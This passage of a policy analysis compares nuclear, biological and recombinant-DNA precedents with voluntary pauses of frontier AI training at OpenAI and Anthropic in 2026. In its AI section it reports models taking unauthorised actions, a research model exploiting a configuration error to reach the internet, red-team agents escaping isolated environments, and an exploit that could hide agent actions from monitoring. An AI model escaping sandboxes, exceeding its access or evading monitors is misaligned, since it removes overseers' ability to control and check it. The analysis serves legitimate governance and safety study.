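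The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave other governments more warning of any attempt to build a bomb for about three years. American officials estimated that Iran could previously have made enough material for one bomb in two or three months, and that the agreement raised this to about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By 2022 American officials put the time at a few weeks. Iran had improved its centrifuges since 2015, partly through small-scale research that the agreement allowed.

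### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined, and around the same time set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the plant, but outside experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. An independent team visited in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

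Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American inspectors visited several sites in 1991, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation the following year. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for about 14 years when Pasechnik defected and 17 when Yeltsin admitted the violation.

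The Biopreparat case is poor evidence for relying on whistleblowers in a closed state. Biopreparat had far more staff than a covert AI programme would need, yet it stayed secret for longer than most proposed halts would last. Foreign intelligence agencies suspected it long before it was exposed, but they could not confirm their suspicions without a right to inspect.

The Biological Weapons Convention did little to delay either superpower. The Soviet programme grew after the treaty took effect, and President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The treaty may have discouraged other states, though nobody can say how many would otherwise have built biological weapons. It also had no inspections to show each side whether the other was complying. Ken Alibek, deputy director of the Soviet weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States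 was cheating too, until he toured its former weapons sites in 1991.

### Pauses in biological research

In July 1974, a group of scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked laboratories to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody enforced the request, but Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere observed it. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. The pause was easy to observe because few laboratories could yet do the work and researchers had good reason to expect it to be short.

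The rules that followed were leakier. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security laboratory in England, because American rules required extreme containment for human DNA. Genentech instead built the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and was the first to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules slowed the Harvard team considerably but hardly delayed human insulin, because Genentech had a permitted way to make it.

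American authorities began to relax the rules around that time, and Genentech's insulin went on sale in 1982. Research expanded quickly, mainly because methods improved and investors saw a market. The seven-month pause was too short to build up much of an overhang.

The US government imposed a longer pause from October 2014 to December 2017. It stopped funding experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, said the pause stopped 21 projects and the agency later exempted ten of them.

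The pause did not bind laboratories with other funding, and its scope depended on how officials classified each project. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology used part of an American grant to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. The NIH had decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover this work, a decision that critics still dispute.

Once the pause ended, the riskiest proposals had to pass a new review. By early 2019 the government had approved two influenza projects, one in Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands, roughly four years after they stopped. There was no obvious surge in this research. Few laboratories did it, most depended on public grants, and no company was waiting to sell the results.

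### The AI companies' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted their own training twice in 2026:

| Developer and start | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, and outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some environments | Other training |
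| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining, to January 2027 | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's summer pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* that the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

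OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the isolated systems where its models train. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this work caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, much of the work on Astra was still suspended on 18 August. The largest run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and the company began releasing Astra less than a week later.

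Anthropic's first pause followed unauthorised actions by its models during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and make its test environments harder to escape. Some environments were still closed at the start of September. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that those transfers had begun in April, so the pause alone does not explain them.

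OpenAI paused frontier training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

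That is a lot of useful work for 11 days, although outsiders could not fully check it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified the fixes. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

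Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the four not prompted by an incident. Amodei said the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before it trained a stronger model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from frontier development to alignment and related projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model can help with research on its successors.

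Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), a Brazilian report, notes that smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic can keep improving its methods before the large run begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, though moving staff is a real sacrifice.

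Competitors kept releasing models throughout. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, 9to5Mac reported. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is a repost and a weaker source than the others.

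None of these pauses can have delayed the first arrival of a capability by much. OpenAI's two add up to about 25 days. Even if they had stopped all its frontier work, the delay would have been only about an eighth of the seven months by which Chinese models lag on average. Anthropic's six weeks would be a fifth. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that also means another company could soon reach the same capability.

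The delay may still set Anthropic back more than it would have a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was then. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in 12 a year earlier. Its shares still rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A single day's price has many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

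Amodei hopes that voluntary steps will spread. He argues that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it. Both companies slowed parts of their training within weeks of each other over the summer, which offers some support, but both were also responding to alarming incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune that the temporary changes were a good first step. He wants frontier companies to pace their work predictably and in a way outsiders can verify, and says companies still seem to lack serious preventive controls.

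### How closely the cases resemble frontier AI

| Case | Few capable actors | Large, visible inputs | Results easy to copy | Strong commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Only for nuclear power |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Partly | No |
| DNA research in the 1970s | At first | No | Yes | From the late 1970s |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
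| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes for training, much less for use | Yes | Yes |

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for restricting AI training through its inputs. Making weapons-grade uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in building a bomb, and both materials give off radiation that helps inspectors track them. Chips don't give off radiation, but frontier training gathers many thousands of them in places with large power supplies. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on training would be no harder than the verification that nuclear inspectors managed. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted comparable intrusion when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

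Baker also notes that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one, and recommends starting AI inspections with an incomplete system that governments can tighten later. But the stronger rules for undeclared nuclear sites came almost 30 years after the treaty opened for signature, and governments would have to learn much faster with AI.

Better methods also weaken a limit on AI much faster than a limit on nuclear weapons. The plutonium bomb of 1945 used about six kilograms of plutonium, and modern weapons probably need around four, so inspectors can look for roughly the same quantity for decades. The compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by a larger proportion in a few months.

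AI models are also easier to copy than enrichment technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Libya from the late 1990s, but Libya had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme. A government that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips.

The biological cases show what could happen if governments did not inspect how chips were used. Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind medicine and vaccine production, and a data centre operator could hide training behind ordinary inference. But the operator would still need a large building full of chips, whereas dangerous biological work can fit in a small laboratory.

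The research pauses held partly because little money was at stake. Genentech got around the DNA rules once it had a product to pursue, and AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Governments could allow states nuclear power while forbidding nuclear weapons because the two need different equipment or different levels of enrichment. AI companies sell the same models that a halt would restrict, so even a company that accepted a limit would want to get as close to it as possible.
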